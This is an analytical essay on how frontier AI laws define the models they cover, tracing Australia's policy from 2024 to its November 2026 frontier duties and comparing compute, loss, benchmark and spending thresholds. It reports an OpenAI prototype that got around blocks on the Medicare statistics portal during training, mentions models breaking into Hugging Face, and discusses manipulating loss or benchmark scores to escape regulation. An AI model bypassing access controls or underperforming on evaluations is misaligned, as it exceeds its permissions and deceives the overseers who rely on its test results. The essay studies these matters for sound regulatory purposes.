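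The results are also specific to the people and models tested. A trained biologist can spot a wrong answer and already has the manual skills, so the same model might help a biologist much more than it helped these novices. The participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the trial ended. By December 2026 all of these were well behind the leading models, so the trial would have to be repeated to learn about current ones. A newer model that made fewer mistakes with DNA sequences would remove one of the main obstacles the novices faced. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

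### How many people use a model, and for what

Compute also predicts risk poorly because, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out, it does not reflect how developers distribute their models or how widely people adopt them. Suppose one in a million conversations with a chatbot includes dangerously wrong medical advice. At 10,000 conversations a day, this happens about once every 100 days. At 100 million conversations a day, it happens about 100 times a day, although the model and its training compute are the same. A single fault in a widely used model can also affect many organisations at once, for example if hundreds of hospitals rely on it.

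The number of users is a weaker guide to the risk of deliberate misuse. The hypothetical protein-design model had the highest expected damage with only ten people trying to misuse it, because each success would be so destructive. A few skilled and malicious users can add more risk than millions of ordinary ones. Once people can download a model, its developer also may not know how many users it has.

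Risk also depends on where a model is used. A model that invents a fact while suggesting cat names does no harm, but the same error could keep an applicant from getting a job if the model is summarising applications for an employer. The *California Report* makes this point about decisions on employment, education, housing, health and criminal justice, where a model can affect the course of somebody's life.

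Compute thresholds are not meant to find harms of this kind, and no adjustment would make them do so. Suppose a company trains a simple program on its past hiring decisions. If its managers used to favour men, the program will probably learn to do the same. The training might take an hour on a laptop, which is about 4 × 10^15 operations if the laptop performs a trillion per second. A threshold low enough to include that program would cover almost every piece of software that learns from data. A regulator can find the discrimination far more easily by comparing how often the program rejects equally qualified men and women. Transformer defends compute thresholds but accepts that they are poorly suited to dealing with racial bias and non-consensual sexual images.

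Cohere worries that thresholds could draw safety researchers' time and money away from such present-day harms. That could happen if a government treated its frontier AI law as its whole AI policy. South Korea avoids this by imposing separate duties for high-impact uses.

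## Australia: from general-purpose guardrails to duties for frontier companies

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed mandatory safety rules for every general-purpose AI model, regardless of how much compute its developer had used. It later shelved the idea of AI-specific duties and relied on existing law. Two years after the proposal, it announced duties for only the developers of the most advanced models. Press reports of the announcement don't include a test for deciding which developers qualify.

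### Two routes to "high-risk"

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources set out the first plan in a 2024 consultation paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. It proposed ten "guardrails", or duties on testing, transparency and accountability, for anyone who develops or supplies high-risk AI. A system or model could count as high-risk in two ways.

The first category of high-risk AI depended on a system's known or foreseeable uses. An organisation would assess those uses itself against six principles. Five cover harm to a person's human rights, to physical or mental health or safety, to legal interests, to groups of people, and to the economy, society, environment or rule of law as a whole. The sixth is the severity and extent of the harm. Software that decides whether job applicants are suitable would be high-risk because it can discriminate and keep people out of work. Software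 that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not be, even if the same employer used both.

When judging severity, an organisation could consider how well its safeguards worked. The European Commission, by contrast, does not let safeguards take a general-purpose model out of its systemic-risk category. The Australian approach would have rewarded careful companies, but each company would have assessed its own safeguards to decide whether it had to follow the rules on testing them.

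The second route was for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The department adapted its definition from a Canadian bill. It covered models that people can use, or that are "capable of being adapted for use, for a variety of purposes", either directly or inside other systems. Nobody can foresee every use of such a model, and the department warned that by the time a risk is foreseeable, it may be too late to prevent the harm. It therefore proposed to apply the guardrails to all GPAI models.

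The department was inconsistent about which GPAI models the second route would cover. It first limited the route to "advanced, highly-capable GPAI models", but eleven pages later it proposed to cover all GPAI models. It then asked how the guardrails might differ for low-risk and high-risk models. If every model is covered because its risks are unforeseeable, there is no obvious way to classify any of them as low-risk. Respondents to the consultation may therefore have had different proposals in mind.

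### What the consultation asked

The consultation lasted four weeks and closed on 4 October 2024, according to a release from the Minister for Industry and Science (2024). Two of its questions dealt directly with scope. One was "Should mandatory guardrails apply to all GPAI models?" The next asked for suitable indicators for defining a GPAI model as high-risk, and gave several examples:

- the same six principles that apply to known uses
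- "technical capability such as FLOPS", with 10^25 and 10^26 as possible thresholds
- the opinion of a panel of scientists
- the government's own advice, or some other indicator

The department gave the compute thresholds only as examples in a question and did not propose either of them. The wording also treats compute as a form of capability. The department made the same mistake when it described President Biden's executive order as applying above certain thresholds of capability, since the order's figures counted operations. (FLOPS with a capital S also usually refers to a chip's speed.) A respondent could have answered in favour of "technical capability" whether they wanted regulators to test what models can do or to count operations.

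The choice between the two figures mattered because no model had officially passed 10^26 FLOP by mid-2024. If Australia had chosen the higher figure, its rules would at first have covered no known models.

### Using generality as the trigger

The case for covering all GPAI models is that a duty can prevent harm only if it applies beforehand, so the law has to identify models in advance. The developer of a narrow product can list its likely uses and judge how much damage they might do, but for a general-purpose model that list is never complete. Testing does not fully solve the problem, because evaluators may not think to test for a skill that later turns out to be dangerous. The developer does know from the start that the model is general, so generality can trigger the duty if capabilities can't be known in time.

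This reasoning has some precedent. The department pointed out that governments already take precautions under serious uncertainty when they regulate food, medicines and chemicals.

But a model with unforeseeable uses is not necessarily high-risk, because generality describes how many kinds of task a model can attempt, and the danger depends on how well it does them. Suppose a student trains a small chatbot with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens. By the 6ND estimate, this takes 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, which one A100 chip running at full speed could complete in about an hour. The chatbot can attempt summaries, poems and simple questions, and other people can adapt it, so it meets the definition. Nobody could list all its uses either, but it would do nearly all of them badly, and it could not plan a cyberattack however cleverly someone prompted it.

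The student's chatbot used about eight million times less training compute than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which is a very good reason not to worry about it. A low compute threshold could have excluded models of this size without anyone having to test them, although compute is a poor guide to which of two large models is more dangerous.

A powerful specialised model, such as the hypothetical protein designer that is good at designing toxins, raises the opposite problem. If it counts as narrow, the second route does not apply. The first route still might, because misuse of the model is foreseeable and the principles include harm to health and society. In this respect the Australian proposal was better than a compute threshold alone, but the developer would have to recognise the danger and classify its own model as high-risk.

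| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | 2024 proposal for all GPAI | 10^25 threshold | 10^26 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's chatbot | 1.2 × 10^18 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Protein designer | 5 × 10^22 | Covered if its foreseeable uses are high-risk | Not covered | Not covered |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

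DeepSeek-V3 is the best argument for the proposal. It mostly outperformed Llama 3.1 405B, and a rule based on generality would have covered both. Such a rule misses hardly any capable general-purpose models, however efficiently their developers train them. It also covers every weak one, which might be acceptable if the only duty were to submit a form, but the guardrails included testing before and after release. A student or a small business could not do that testing properly, and a regulator would learn very little from the results.

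### Disagreement about the scope

The Reserve Bank of Australia, the country's central bank, objected that the definition of general-purpose AI (GPAI) did not separate general models from narrow ones. The department had defined narrow AI as AI that cannot handle a broader range of problems unless someone redesigns it. The bank's *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* gives the example of a simple statistical model that classifies flowers. Redesigning it to classify trees might count as adaptation, which would make the flower classifier a general-purpose model.

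The example is a little strained, since a model rebuilt to recognise trees is arguably a new model. But the bank found a real gap, because a law that covers anything people can adapt has to specify how much work still counts as adapting. The European Commission's indicative criterion for general-purpose models, 10^23 FLOP of training compute, partly avoids this question because the flower classifier is far below it. The bank did not ask for a compute threshold, but its example is a good reason to have a low one.

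The bank also thought the six principles were too broad. Economists have long used statistical models as one of many inputs to forecasts and policy decisions, and it was unclear whether such a model would count as high-risk. The bank feared that this uncertainty would discourage careful organisations from using AI at all.

The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney wanted to make the risk assessment more precise. Its submission, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (Farthing, Perry and colleagues, 2024), recommended a matrix of factors grounded in international human rights law, which already defines many harms and has methods for weighing them against other interests. It added possible public benefits and the risk of financial loss to the factors. Edward Santow, who co-wrote the submission, belonged to the temporary expert group that had advised the government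 on high-risk AI.

Their most useful additions would let someone other than the developer judge a system. A developer unsure of its own assessment could ask an independent authority to review it, and a minister could designate a system as high-risk, or prohibit it, if the system restricted human rights without justification. The European Commission has a similar power to designate models, though on different grounds. Both additions would help with the toxin-designing protein model, because its developer might misjudge it. A matrix helps less with a general-purpose model whose uses nobody yet knows, because an assessor has to guess at the benefits as well as the harms.

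A Senate committee wanted the broader scope written into law. The Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024), completed that November, recommends a dedicated AI law for the whole economy, with principles and a list of high-risk uses that regulators could add to. The list would explicitly include general-purpose models such as large language models. This would have settled the Reserve Bank's question for language models, but by treating a type of model as a use, so a language model doing a low-risk task would be on the same list as software that decides who gets a loan.

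The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, took nearly the opposite position. Its final inquiry report, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, argued that Australia should use existing laws to limit harm and introduce AI-specific rules only as a last resort. The Commission thought AI was likely to raise labour productivity by about 4.3% over the next decade, though with considerable uncertainty, and worried that poorly designed regulation would hold back adoption. This is a good objection to guardrails for payroll software and student chatbots, but a less persuasive one to rules for a handful of very capable models, since their developers could comply without putting much of that gain at risk.

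### The National AI Plan

In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government sided with the Productivity Commission and did not go ahead with the mandatory guardrails. *Keep Australians safe*, a page of the plan published by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, leaves each existing regulator responsible for AI harms in its own field. For example, privacy officials would deal with the misuse of personal data, and medical regulators with software that diagnoses patients.

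This made the definition of high-risk AI unnecessary for the time being, because a government has to decide which models are high-risk only if it plans to impose extra requirements on them. Companies could still follow the guardrails voluntarily. *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes Australia's approach in this period as reliance on voluntary guidance.

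The plan relied on a new AI Safety Institute for risks that no single regulator is responsible for. Its job is to test and monitor new AI capabilities, share what it learns, and advise ministers and regulators, who keep the legal powers. The Minister for Industry and Innovation (2025) said the institute would allow the government to assess risks as they change. If it works well, it could warn a regulator about a dangerous capability regardless of how much compute was used to train the model. But it can only test models it has access to, and developers may not want to share unreleased models.

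The institute also has a small budget. The government pledged A$29.9 million to set it up, according to Michael West Media's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians*. *Red warning light*, a commentary from the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, puts funding for the UK's institute at about A$460 million in the 2025 spending review and for Canada's at about A$50 million over five years. It also reports that OpenAI spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025, or about US$52 million a day, which is more than the entire pledge for the Australian institute.

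The Australian Government (2026) formally replied to the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, about sixteen months after the committee's report. The reply compared AI with electricity and the internet, other general-purpose technologies that changed how people work. The comparison suits the plan because governments mostly regulate the use of electricity, through rules on wiring, appliances and workplaces. But they also regulate power stations, and the plan had no equivalent rules for the companies that train the largest models.

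In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a change of course. In *AI in Australia's interests*, he promised a set of Australian Standards for AI, which a new Office of AI in his department would draft. Much of the plan concerned the energy and water that data centres use, and payment for writers and artists whose work companies use in training.

Five days after the speech, ministers added a list of consumer safety priorities, including privacy, workplace safety, consumer law and a "digital duty of care". A release on the Attorney-General's Department website describes this last item as a duty on AI companies to build in safety and deal with potential harm in advance. Henry Fraser, a legal scholar at the Queensland University of Technology, welcomed the new energy but objected that most of the priorities were old policies the government had put off for months or years, and that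 they fitted awkwardly under the heading of AI safety.

These priorities continued much of the work of the first route from 2024, since they address harm through how people and companies use AI. None of them provides a way to identify unusually capable models. The government began working on that problem only after one such model entered an Australian government website.

### The Medicare portal

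On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got around blocks on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal, a website with data from Australia's universal healthcare system, and accessed both public and non-public files. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying that the model obtained no personal details. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the data were aggregated and had since become public. CNA's *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) describes the model as a prototype that bypassed safeguards during training.

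The incident came before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, but OpenAI did not disclose it until September.

Most ways of selecting models would have had trouble covering this one. Its task was harmless, so an assessment of intended uses probably wouldn't have flagged it. It was still in training, so duties that begin when a company releases a model would have come too late. A compute threshold could have covered it, but only if the law counted planned operations. Suppose a company plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations and its model breaks into a website when the run is 40% complete. The company has then used 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the American threshold. California's definition of a frontier developer avoids this problem by counting the compute a company intends to use.

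The low level of damage also matters because California makes most kinds of incident reportable only if they cause death, injury or a catastrophe. Viewing aggregated medicine statistics causes none of these. If Australia copied that list, it might still not hear of the next such incident, even if it defined its frontier companies perfectly.

The government commissioned a rapid review in September. The review's 18 recommendations include considering a duty to report, within a set time, cyber incidents and "misaligned" behaviour, in which a model acts against what people intended. Such a duty could cover the Medicare break-in without anyone having to prove injury. The reviewers also wanted the government to examine a "failure to prevent" offence, under which a company can be guilty because it did not do enough to stop someone else's wrongdoing. Australia already has one for foreign bribery.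 An offence of this type would suit AI because prosecutors may find it hard to show that anyone at the company intended a break-in.

The government accepted all 18 recommendations, but to accept a recommendation to consider a reporting duty is not to create one.

Parliament had set up its own committee on AI in August. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the committee wrote to Albanese in October and recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also recommended that companies be allowed to train new models in Australia only if security agencies get early access to them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. He also said that new monitoring would let staff stop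 training if a model used the internet in a way it shouldn't.

### Six duties for an undefined group

On 10 November 2026 Albanese announced the new rules for "frontier AI companies", which the government describes as developers of the most technologically advanced models. EconoTimes lists six duties. A company that wants to operate in Australia would have to:

1. keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
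2. manage serious risks from its models
3. allow independent evaluations
4. report incidents quickly
5. publish its safety and security frameworks
6. comply with standards that the government updates as technology changes

A new regulator would enforce the duties and work with the AI Safety Institute. It could impose "significant penalties", according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), though the government has not specified the amounts. Lexie White's report for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, presents the rules as the government's response to the Medicare incident.

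The duties fit that incident reasonably well. Security controls during development would apply to a prototype, and prompt reporting would shorten a three-month silence. The fifth duty resembles what California already requires of large frontier developers. The third goes further than California's law, which makes companies describe the role of outside evaluators but doesn't give them a right to examine a model.

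None of the press accounts gives a threshold for being a frontier AI company, whether in computing operations, capability scores or revenue. The government has said it will do more work and consultation before releasing further details. Until then, "most technologically advanced" could mean the top three models in the world or the top fifty.

It is also unclear whether the duties will apply to the whole company or only to particular models. A company might have one world-leading model, several cheaper ones and a dozen prototypes. If the duties cover only the leading model, they may not cover the next prototype that gets into a government website. If they cover everything the company develops, it would have to apply security controls to a small translation model because it also makes a large general one. That would waste some effort, but the security controls around prototypes would no longer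 depend on estimates of how capable an unfinished model is.

Reports also differ on when a bill will arrive:

| Report | What it covers | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| ACS's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* | The national AI standards announced in July | Introduced to parliament in early 2027 |
| CBA Newsroom's *PM says 'world-first' AI standards to become law within a year* (2026) | The same standards | Passed by early 2027 |
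| EconoTimes, 10 November | The six frontier duties | No date announced |
| Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* | The six frontier duties | Legislation in early 2027 |

Mills probably took the date from the July plan, and the article's headline wrongly states that Australia has already legislated the duties. The government could put both sets of rules in one bill but has not announced that it will, and it appears to have given no date for the frontier duties. On 20 November the regulator was still only planned, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026).

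The parliamentary committee's final report, released later that month, did not change this, and none of its recommendations is law. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports more than 40 recommendations, including a permanent parliamentary committee to oversee AI.

### A definition for a country that imports its models

In 2024 the department gave one reason to align with other countries' rules: most of the highly capable general-purpose models are developed outside Australia. Alignment would save developers work, since one that had already counted its training operations for the EU or California could report the same figure to the Australian government. But the foreign thresholds differ by a factor of ten, so the government would still have to choose one.

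A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would keep the group small. If the number of models has grown as Kumar and Manning forecast, only about ten worldwide now exceed it. But the threshold wouldn't match the government's description, because it would miss some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026.

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover most of those models, along with many ordinary ones. The same forecast implies about 65 models would be covered. If a thorough evaluation of each cost A$1 million, two rounds would cost A$130 million, more than four times what the government pledged for its institute. Developers could pay for the evaluations, but the regulator would still need staff who understood the results. A rebuttable presumption, as in the EU, could exempt weaker models, but Australian officials would have to judge each company's arguments.

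Australia could also leave out numerical thresholds and have the regulator decide which models are the most advanced, perhaps with the scientific panel that the department mentioned in 2024. Importing models makes this easier, because many reach Australian customers after testers elsewhere have published scores. The regulator would then have evidence that did not exist when the developer planned the training run. It could also cover any model on the European Commission's list of models with systemic risk. Australia would then repeat the Commission's mistakes, and the list would not help with a prototype that its developer has not disclosed to any government.

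Australia has less bargaining power than the EU. It has about 28 million people, around a sixteenth of the EU's population, and a developer can decide that the market is not worth the effort of complying. Suppose duties unique to Australia cost each company A$3 million a year. A company that earns A$300 million there could easily afford this, but one that earns A$2 million would leave or never enter the market, and Australian customers would have fewer suppliers. A broad definition is therefore most harmful when the duties are expensive and different from those elsewhere. If companies can comply by submitting the safety framework they already wrote for California, it matters much less whether the law covers ten models or 65.

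Australians can use some models even if the developer does no business in Australia. DeepSeek, for example, publishes its models' parameters, and anyone in Melbourne can download them. The November duties are for companies seeking to operate in the country, so they may not apply to a developer that only puts files online. The government could place duties on Australian firms that host or adapt such a model, just as the 2024 proposal covered suppliers as well as developers. But a small hosting firm cannot protect a foreign company's training run from theft, and it may not know how much compute the run used.

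The government would have more control over models that companies train in Australia. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that the parliamentary committee supports expanding local computing capacity, with conditions on companies that train advanced models there. Inspectors could compare the training compute a developer reports with the number of chips in the data centre and the hours they ran. For a model trained abroad, they would have to rely on the developer's word or another government's records.

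## Other ways to decide which models a law covers

Australia has not yet decided what makes a developer a "frontier AI company", and it could use a criterion other than training compute. A law could cover models that have a particular dangerous skill, predict text unusually well, or score highly across many benchmarks. It could also cover every model made by a company that spends more than a set amount on research.

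To compare these options, it helps to ask when the result is known, who measures it, which models are misclassified, and how easily a developer could change the result without changing what the model can do. Training compute does very well on timing but badly on errors.

### Testing for the dangerous skill

If lawmakers are worried about models that help amateurs make biological weapons, the most direct rule would cover any model with that ability. It would apply regardless of how efficiently the model was trained and whether the ability came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or a larger teacher model. It would also cover a hypothetical protein-design model that is good at designing toxins but was trained with too little compute to reach a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

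The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, describes one such test in a technical report. Evaluators ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without it, and compare the two groups' success rates. Hong and colleagues ran a test of this kind with 153 novices. Suppose a law covers any model that at least doubles a novice's chance of success. The trial's 95% interval included effects both below and above that threshold, so a court's decision would depend on the burden of proof. The law would cover these models if developers had to prove that their models fell below the threshold, but not if the regulator had to prove that they reached it.

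Automated tests, in which a model answers expert questions or tries to break into a practice computer network, cost much less than such a trial, but they are weaker evidence of how much the model would help a real person.

Tests can also understate what a model can do, because evaluators may not find the approach that makes it succeed. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task once in 100 attempts on average. Evaluators who try it 100 times have a 37% chance of seeing no successes, while a criminal who tries 500 times will almost certainly get one. Outside evaluators may have only a few weeks with a model and may be unable to turn off its safety filters, while its users have months and can try tools built after the evaluation. The developer has the best access, but also the strongest reason to stop looking early if finding a dangerous skill would bring its model under the law.

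Capability test results also arrive late. Evaluators can test unfinished versions of a model during training, at extra cost, but a law that relied only on these tests could not require a developer to protect a training run from its first day.

Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, argued in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were not on track to fill the role people expected of them. Many plans for governing AI depend on these evaluations, including the safety commitments that 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024. If evaluations are too unreliable for deciding when a company should add safeguards, they are also too unreliable to be the only basis for deciding whether the law applies to it. They are more useful for deciding what a developer the law already covers has to do, because then only a few models need testing and the regulator can demand proper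 access to them.

### Pretraining loss

Loss, which measures a model's prediction error in pretraining, is an intermediate measure between compute and capability. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI developers use loss to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki expresses loss as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

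Pachocki reasons that the many techniques developers use mostly harness intelligence that comes from a single, simpler process, training a model to predict a very large amount of data. Better prediction should therefore be a sign of progress in everything built on top of it. To start the exchange, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, reports that OpenAI measured them all on the same text, taken from its own codebase and kept out of training.

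The proposal itself is for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches some concrete milestone. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four problems that Pachocki acknowledges. It is hard to compare companies, the number has no direct link to particular dangers, it leaves out progress after pretraining, and nobody knows how low loss can go. (The last of these is the unknown E in the Chinchilla formula.)

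Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December with the company's own loss curve and three objections. The most important is that loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces the comparison, in which the capability scores come from an index that Anthropic calculates:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
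| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had nearly the same loss as one another, but scored 130, 133 and 140. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

The other two objections appear in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). First, a developer could avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing, by adjusting its training so that the loss got worse but the model stayed just as capable. Second, if companies could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning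 environments (simulated tasks on which models practise) and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen and colleagues give an example of how a developer could manipulate loss. A model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. If it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite. That trick would be easy to notice, but there are probably subtler versions. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to recover abilities that its developer had hidden.

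### Could loss decide which models a law covers?

Pachocki and Kaplan were both discussing how to slow AI development until safety work catches up. Some of the objections matter less when the aim is to classify models for a law. A limit on loss pushes companies towards reinforcement learning because they are not allowed to cross it. If crossing it only meant notifying a regulator and doing some tests, few companies would redesign their training to avoid that.

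Loss also has an advantage over compute because it reflects improvements in pretraining methods. Chinchilla and Gopher used the same compute, but Chinchilla predicted text better, so a loss threshold could cover Chinchilla but not Gopher. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes a METR employee who thinks for this reason that perplexity is much better than compute alone, though perhaps not exactly the right metric. Loss also takes little compute to measure once the model exists. Running a 400-billion-parameter model over 10 million tokens takes about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, which one A100 chip at full speed could do in about seven hours.

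Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the two loss curves fall but not the loss values themselves, as oaoage explains. That could be enough for a voluntary pause, in which each company stops at a point on its own curve. Comparing companies is much harder under a law, because the law has to apply one number to all of them.

Part of the difficulty is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats a long word as a single token and gives it a probability of one in eight. Its loss on that token is 2.08. Another model splits the word into three tokens and gives each a probability of one half. The whole word still has a probability of one in eight, but the average loss per token is only 0.69. A regulator could correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. The regulator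 would also need its own collection of text, which it would have to keep secret and replace regularly so that developers could not train on it. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could make a shared dataset fairly easily. That seems technically right, but the choice of text would be contentious, since coding models would have a lower loss on a collection full of computer code than on a collection of novels.

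The measurement would also have to be very precise. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, increasing compute tenfold from 5.9 × 10^24 to 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP lowers the loss by only 0.035, so an error of 0.01 in the loss would correspond to nearly a doubling of compute. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI admits its test text is small, and that Toby Ord, who wrote on inference scaling, suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement.

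None of this would fix the problem with reinforcement learning. A law that covered models with a loss below 0.88 on OpenAI's measure would include GPT-4.5 but leave out o3, which scored 12 points higher on capability. Raising the threshold to 0.903 would include o3 but still leave out o1. By Mowshowitz's reading of the graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released nearly three years apart, had almost the same loss, so one threshold could hardly have separated them. A compute total at least includes the operations used for reinforcement learning, even if it gives them too little weight.

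It is also hard to predict how long the threshold would last. Cotra and Denain find that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. A threshold set 0.044 below the best model's loss would have lasted two years at the old rate, but would last less than four months at the new one. How much extra capability the faster fall represents is unclear, because Epoch AI's capability index has no matching break in its trend. METR has suggested that this mismatch may arise because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). This is only a hypothesis, and it comes from a research note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its full reports.

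Loss could still be useful as a second piece of evidence, though a high loss should not exempt a developer. If a developer reports little compute but its model has an unusually low loss, the regulator has a reason to look at that model more closely.

### One number from many benchmarks

A benchmark tests the finished model, so its score reflects what the model gained from reinforcement learning. But any single benchmark eventually stops separating the best models from the rest as scores approach the maximum. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score much above 93% without cheating. A law written in 2023 to cover models scoring above 85% would have picked out the best models at the time,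 but by 2025 it would have covered many ordinary ones.

Epoch AI's index avoids this by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial set of notes, it uses item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. In a common form of the method, the expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

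C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise as capability increases. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 1, a hard one has a difficulty of 3, and a is 1 for both. If one model scores 73% on the easy benchmark and another scores 27% on the hard one, the formula gives both models a capability of 2, although they have no test in common. This works because the researchers know from other models that took both benchmarks that one is harder than the other.

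A legislature that wanted to use such an index would have to specify a version as well as a threshold, because two organisations can give the same model different scores. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method for its own use, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to *Epoch AI*, another page of the same notes, the internal and public data overlap little, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. The scores in Kaplan's comparison therefore cannot be compared directly with those on Epoch AI's public list.

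The law would also need a rule for updates to the index. Researchers recalculate the whole scale whenever they add benchmarks or models. If the threshold is 150, an unchanged model might move from 149.6 to 150.2, and its developer would acquire new duties. Freezing the index would prevent this, but its benchmarks would eventually become too easy to distinguish the best models, as MMLU did. A sensible compromise would let a public body adopt a new version once a year and judge each model by the version in force at its release. That body would have to be able to run the tests itself, or the law would in effect let a private research group decide who is covered.

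The law would also have to specify how much time and which tools a model gets during testing, because a reasoning model can score much higher with more time and better tools. It would have to specify the benchmarks too, because the index can estimate a score from any subset of them. Otherwise, a developer that wanted a low score could submit results only from the tests its model is worst at. For example, Anthropic's models have been weaker on images than their general capability would predict, so a few image benchmarks would make them look less capable than they are.

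Gaming would probably get worse once the index had legal force. Companies currently try to get high benchmark scores because they publish them to attract customers. A company that wanted to stay out of a law would want low scores, and it is easy to make a good model do badly on a test. Marketing would discourage this to some extent, since a company could not easily report a low score to the regulator while advertising the same model as the best in the world. This would not deter companies from lowering the scores of models they use only internally.

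Even without manipulation, an index averages a model's results across benchmarks, so a model with exceptional skill in toxin design and poor results elsewhere would score low. The index is therefore a better guide to which models are the most advanced, which is the EU's legal test, than to which are dangerous. The European Commission can already add benchmarks to that test, and an index would suit the test better than any single benchmark.

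### Regulating developers by what they spend

All these tests, including compute, apply to individual models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that a law should instead apply to companies that spend very large amounts on AI research and development, regardless of how much compute went into a particular model. A company's security, experiments and internal use of unreleased models all affect the public, and none of them belongs to a single finished model. Financial regulators already take a company-based approach to very large banks, which they supervise more strictly as whole institutions instead of loan by loan.

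This approach addresses several weaknesses of compute thresholds. Whether a company is covered does not depend on how it divides its computation between pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data, or on whether it distils one model into another. Anthropic would be covered even though some Claude models advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP. The unfinished OpenAI prototype that got into the Australian Medicare portal would also be covered, because the duties would already apply to OpenAI. A start-up would know that it was exempt without counting operations.

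Research spending is also a better measure of a company's resources than revenue, which SB 53 uses, because a threshold based on spending would cover a start-up that has no sales but spends billions of dollars from investors.

A spending threshold would miss small developers that build dangerous models, such as the university group with the toxin-designing model or a very efficient company that trained a leading model on a modest budget. The biggest spenders usually reach new general capabilities first, so the law would still cover most of the models that matter for early warning. This applies much less to specialised biology models, which cost little to train.

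Released weights cause a different problem for a law that covers companies based on their spending. Suppose a company that spends $3 billion a year publishes a model's parameters, and a ten-person firm removes the model's safeguards and improves its hacking skills with a little reinforcement learning. The law can require the large company to consider this risk before it publishes, but the small firm has no duties. If the original developer spends $300 million a year instead, neither company has any duties. A compute threshold is slightly better here because the compute used to train the original model still counts after someone modifies it. Under SB 53, a modified copy of a frontier model is still a frontier model, although it is doubtful whether the person who modified it is a frontier developer.

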